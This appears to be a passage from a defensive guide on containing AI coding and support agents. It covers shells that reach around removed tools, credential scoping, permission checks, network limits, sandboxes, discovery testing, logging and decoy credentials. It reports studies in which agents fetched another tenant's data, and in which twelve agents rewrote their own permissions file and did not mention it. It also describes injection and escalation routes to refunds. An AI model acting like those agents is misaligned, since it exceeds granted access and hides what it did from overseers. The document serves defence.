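*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) examines how many actions an agent can still perform after the tools for them are removed. A commercial coding agent listed the 143 tools its host offered in one session and sorted them into ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file or sending someone a message. For each kind, Takashita removed every tool that could produce it, except the shell, and checked whether the agent could still get the same result.

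The shell alone was enough for five of the ten actions. It could write files, start programs, use the network, change the code repository and read secrets from the environment. The other five included messaging a person and publishing something, which the shell couldn't do because it had no account for either.

In the Toronto story, the shell did have such an account, because the employee was signed in to the mail program, and the agent could use that credential. Deleting the messaging tools therefore did not stop that agent, but it would have stopped Takashita's, which had no such credential within reach.

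Removing only the shell would have achieved even less. Takashita's agent would have lost only the ability to read secrets, because a named tool covered each of the other effects. The study covers a single session and relies on the agent's own reading of its tool descriptions, so the five-five split may not hold elsewhere. But the same problem is likely to appear in other coding agents, because most have a shell and a shell can be used for so many things.

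A defender therefore needs limits that apply whichever route the agent takes, mainly limits on the agent's credentials, the services it uses, its network connections and the machine it runs on.

### A separate, narrow credential

In the Toronto story, the mail service treated the request as coming from the employee. If the agent had used its own account, without permission to send mail, the service could have rejected the script's message just as it would have rejected a call from an MCP tool.

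Giving an agent an account with few permissions also limits what it can discover. An agent using an employee's account may see years of messages, shared folders and the names of every internal site the employee can open. An account made for Marrowby's support agent would show it little besides the ticket archive.

NHIMG, an industry group that deals with the identities of software and AI agents, recommends issuing credentials for a single task and letting them expire when the task ends. The model also doesn't need to read the credentials. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype in which the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the text the model reads contains only decoy credentials.

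These limits don't help if the agent can reach a stronger credential. NHIMG warns that an agent can often find another route when one is closed if old scripts or embedded secrets still work. The support agent's own account might have narrow permissions, but the agent could bypass them by using a developer's login saved on the same machine. A narrow credential also doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access it has, such as by reading tickets unrelated to the current customer.

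Giving an agent its own account makes it harder for the agent to do work that depends on a person's access. For example, an assistant with its own mailbox can't find the contract somebody sent its user last week unless the user shares it. Short-lived credentials can also expire halfway through a long job, and then somebody has to decide whether to renew them.

### Permission checks in the service itself

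Every route to sending an email ends at the mail service, which makes it a good place to block an agent's request. Greenberg recommends deciding there whether to allow it. A billing system or database is also a good place to block requests, provided that it can distinguish the agent from the employee. If the agent uses the employee's account, the service can't identify which requests to block as the agent's.

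A permission check can work correctly and still allow more access than the task needs. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) reports 373 trials with eight model configurations on a system that holds data for several hotels. In the first version, the agent named a hotel in each call, and the server checked that the agent's credential covered that hotel. The credential covered several hotels, although the agent was working for only one.

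In 41 of those trials, an ordinary-sounding business request gave the agent a reason to look at another hotel's data. Agents tried to get the data in 26 trials, and the server returned it every time. Three versions of GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of their trials, but the server would have returned the data to them too.

The researchers then removed the hotel from the tool's arguments and had the server take it from the agent's session instead. Over 56 trials with the same kind of request, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. Twelve agents still got the data by using a shell to edit the file where the test setup stored the session's permissions. All twelve ran on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none mentioned the change in its answer.

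That weakness was in the test setup. The real system carries the permissions in a signed token, which an agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. The researchers tested that system with seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid token, and it rejected them all. The experiment still makes a strong case for fixing the argument and the permissions together, because removing the argument did little to limit an agent that could rewrite its own permissions.

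Marrowby has the same problem with dental practices. Its support agent can read any practice's invoices, so text planted in one practice's ticket could get the agent to fetch another practice's invoices. For each ticket, Marrowby could issue a token that names the practice, and the billing server could refuse requests for any other practice's invoices. Marrowby would have to take the name from the customer's login, because anyone can type a practice's name into a ticket.

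The data a query can reach also depends on whether the database or the application applies the filter. Baig and colleagues describe both designs. If the database applies it, a query that bypasses the filter fails with an error, whereas if a module in the application applies it, a query that bypasses the module returns every hotel's data. The system they measured filters in the application, because filtering in the database requires changes to the database that many teams aren't allowed to make.

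These checks don't hide much. The agent still knows that invoices exist, and can still read everything about the practice it is helping. The checks can also slow queries. One way of writing the hotel filter made them 57 times slower, though a different form restored the speed where the database had a suitable index. The checks also make some legitimate work impossible. If an outage led Marrowby to charge 40 practices twice, an agent restricted to one practice per ticket would see each mistake separately and miss the pattern.

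### Outbound network access closed by default

The machine an agent runs on can block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of destinations. The agent then can't find internal services by trying addresses, and scripts it writes can't send data to a stranger's server.

The machine has to enforce limits on what an agent can reach, as Anthropic's test models showed when they reached real companies over a connection that their prompts said didn't exist. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until its containment is proven to prevent that.

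Limits on what an agent can reach have to be tested, because a setting may not do what its name suggests. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built an isolated laboratory for studying attacks by agents and found that its container settings did not reliably block outgoing traffic from a monitoring program. After repairs, the program could still look up public domain names, and blocking this required a separate rule on the host machine.

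An agent on a restricted network can still reach the permitted destinations. The restriction also may not affect MCP tools, because the host makes those calls, often from outside the restricted environment. If Marrowby blocked all network access from the support agent's shell, the agent could still send text to customers through `reply_to_ticket`.

A list of destinations can't distinguish between two actions on the same site either. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to comment on one issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. It only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but a network rule can only allow or block GitLab as a whole. A rule about clicks and keystrokes would be no better, because the same click can mean different things. The researchers point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests the browser sends, since those show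 which issue the agent is changing. The website's developers have to specify what each request means.

Closed networks hinder coding agents most, because these agents often need to install packages or read documentation. A support agent might also need to check a vendor's status page during an outage. Administrators can add exceptions, but an exception for a site where anyone can upload files also gives the agent somewhere to send data.

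### A sandbox without the user's files and logins

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run. If the agent in the Toronto story had run its script in a sandbox without the employee's mail program, the script would have had no way to send the message.

To limit discovery, a sandbox should exclude the user's personal files, saved logins and browser sessions. It should also exclude internal name lookup, the service that translates the names of a company's systems into network addresses. An agent that can query this service can guess the name of a payroll system and learn that it exists, even if every connection to payroll is blocked. Marrowby could let the sandbox look up only the names on its list of permitted destinations.

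Ready-made sandboxes are becoming common. GitHub made local sandboxing for its Copilot assistant generally available on 7 October 2026 at no extra charge. Lee (2026) notes in *Governance Is Getting Bundled Too. Your Evidence Shouldn’t Be* that organisations can set restrictions that developers can't weaken. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP-related projects, the latest version of Docker's sandbox specification puts an agent's permissions inside the container image, the package from which the environment starts. A team could then review the permissions along with the rest of the software.

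*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a finer control for coding agents. While a tool runs, the system intercepts its network requests and system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file). It allows or denies each one based on what the tool is supposed to do. The same check therefore applies to shell scripts and purpose-built tools. When the system denies a request, the agent receives an explanation with the tool's output, which may help it notice that the tool is doing something harmful. A language model makes some of these decisions, so they can be wrong in the same ways as those of the guard models discussed earlier.

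A sandbox can't protect what somebody puts inside it. If Marrowby copied in a whole project folder, including a settings file that contained a payment key, the agent could find the key. A sandbox can also be inconvenient. An agent without the user's browser session can't fill in a form on a site that has no other interface, and a developer may struggle to reproduce a fault that depends on their own machine's settings.

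### Checking what an agent can discover

Greenberg suggests starting with an action that matters before looking at the tool list. The tester lists every way the agent could perform that action and records whose identity each one presents to the service. In Greenberg's email example, the routes are the MCP tool, the shell, a browser already signed in to webmail, and any access token in the agent's environment.

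Two more steps turn this into a test of discovery:

1. Choose an action.
2. List the routes to it, including routes through other agents and people.
3. Record the identity that the service sees on each route.
4. Request the tool list with each of those identities, and compare it with the list the agent is supposed to have.
5. Try each route from inside the agent's own environment, on a test copy with invented records.

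Some evidence suggests that tracing what a program can reach works better than searching its code for banned words. Takashita planted eight security holes in a trading program. An automated check that traced what each part of the program could reach caught all eight, while the older check, which searched for banned words, caught two. Takashita designed both the holes and the new check, so the new check's perfect score is weaker evidence than the older check's low score.

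#### Refunds at Marrowby

Take the version of the support agent with five tools, which isn't supposed to issue refunds. Marrowby's test might produce this:

| Route to a refund | Identity the service sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Call `issue_refund` by name | The support agent | The billing server refuses. |
| Open the payment company's website in a signed-in browser | A finance employee | The refund goes through. |
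| Use a payment key left on the host's machine | Marrowby itself | The refund goes through, whatever the amount. |
| Edit the billing database from a command line | The billing software | The database accepts a false credit. |
| Escalate the ticket to the billing queue | The billing agent | The billing agent reads the ticket and pays. |

If Marrowby had tested only the MCP route, it would have concluded that its support agent couldn't issue refunds.

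The problems in the next three rows are fairly simple to fix. The agent can run in a sandbox without the employee's browser profile. Marrowby can move the payment key to the billing server's machine, and should replace it in case somebody has copied it. The database can reject connections from anywhere but the billing server.

The last row is harder, because the support agent has to be able to pass tickets on. No sandbox or network rule would help, since each agent uses only the access it is meant to have. The billing agent would have to check the payment records for the duplicate charge itself instead of trusting the escalated ticket. The billing server could also cap how much that agent can pay out without a person's approval.

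Step 4 is a comparison of lists. The support agent is supposed to see one billing tool, `read_invoice`, and its own token produces exactly that. But its real list depends on every credential it can get hold of. If $C$ is the set of those credentials and $L(c)$ is the list the server returns for credential $c$, then the agent can discover

$$D = \bigcup_{c \in C} L(c)$$

Suppose the tester finds the billing agent's token in a settings file that both agents can read. That token's list has four tools, including `issue_refund`, so $D$ has four tools as well. The billing server has filtered both lists correctly, so Marrowby would have to fix the file rather than the server.

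The tester should also request the lists of resources and prompts, because a gateway may filter only the tools. Outside MCP, the tester should check what the identity can list in other services, such as the databases and storage folders in a cloud account.

Asking the agent what it can do, as Takashita did, is a useful start, but a model may leave out a tool or not account for what a shell makes possible. An administrator's laptop is a poor place to run the test because its logins and network access are different. Marrowby would need to repeat the test whenever it changes the host, the credentials or the servers. Permissions on a single machine can also change whenever somebody signs in to a new website.

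### Logging lists and refusals

Marrowby's billing server can record each request for its tool list, along with the credential, the time and the machine it came from. Most requests will be routine, but any that don't fit the agent's usual pattern are worth investigating, such as one made with the support agent's token from a machine where that agent doesn't run.

The company can learn more from refused calls, because an agent normally calls only tools it can see. Refused calls can still cause false alarms, for instance when the billing team withdraws a tool and many agents call it before their hosts update their tool lists. A single agent that calls many missing tools deserves attention sooner.

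Logs can also attribute actions to the wrong agent. In the hotel experiment, some agents used another trial's session file, and the server recorded their actions under that trial's name. As a result, one agent that had behaved properly appeared to have leaked data. Baig and colleagues note that most production logs would have the same problem, because they identify agents by their credentials.

The researchers' first detector also missed seven of the 12 agents that altered their permissions. It looked for session files in unexpected places, but those seven had edited the file they were originally given. The detector found all 12 once it checked which permissions were in force at each call. So Marrowby should log what the credential allowed at the time of each call, as well as the credential's name. The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms such a detector would raise in a working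 company.

The billing server's log can't record refunds made by other routes. A refund made through the signed-in browser would appear only in the payment company's records, under the finance employee's name. To notice it, Marrowby would have to compare those records with its own ledger.

### Decoy credentials and records

A decoy is a fake asset that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. Tracebit's *Let your agent execute your deception strategy* describes files that look like payroll records or board presentations and contain fake credentials. Any attempt to check or use the credentials raises an alert. A company can put these files anywhere its agents can reach, including shared drives and support cases, and if it records where it put each one, it can tell where an intruder has been. Tracebit sells this service and gives no measurements of how well it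 works.

Ghifiardi did measure decoys, in a small laboratory with a mock service that held invented records. The service originally leaked a real key through a page meant for debugging. A small model attacked it 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Debugging page | Attacks that exported the records | Attackers detected and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
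| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the leak prevented all the thefts, and the decoy added no further protection that the experiment could measure. With only 20 trials, the true success rate against either defence could be as high as 16%. The decoy did help detect attacks, because all but one of the attackers that faced it used the fake key. That one ran out of turns without getting anything.

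The position of the decoy seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the leak open and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. A somewhat larger model ignored them, found the real key and exported the records in six requests. There was only one session for each type of decoy, but a larger result is consistent with this. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which decoy addresses beside a real weakness reduced attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. It also cites a system that led attackers into a simulated machine, with no real break-ins reported across 15 tasks with three attempts at each. Capable attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise decoys, and that models are trained to resist the planted instructions some decoys rely on.

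For Marrowby, this suggests putting a decoy payment key where the test found the real one. An agent looking for a way to issue refunds would probably find it there.

Legitimate AI agents can use a decoy, contrary to the old assumption that honest users never touch one. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose the decoy when it came across it, and lost its access. In another, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Two runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an alert doesn't prove an attack.

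Marrowby would probably want the alert anyway, since a support agent needs fixing if it tries keys it finds, even when nobody has manipulated it. The response should be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's system blocked only the client that had used the decoy, for 15 minutes. In a separate test with a real decoy login service, the block took effect within about 0.3 seconds, and another client completed all 100 of its requests. At Marrowby, a block like that would delay a few tickets while somebody read the agent's transcript to find out why it had used the key.
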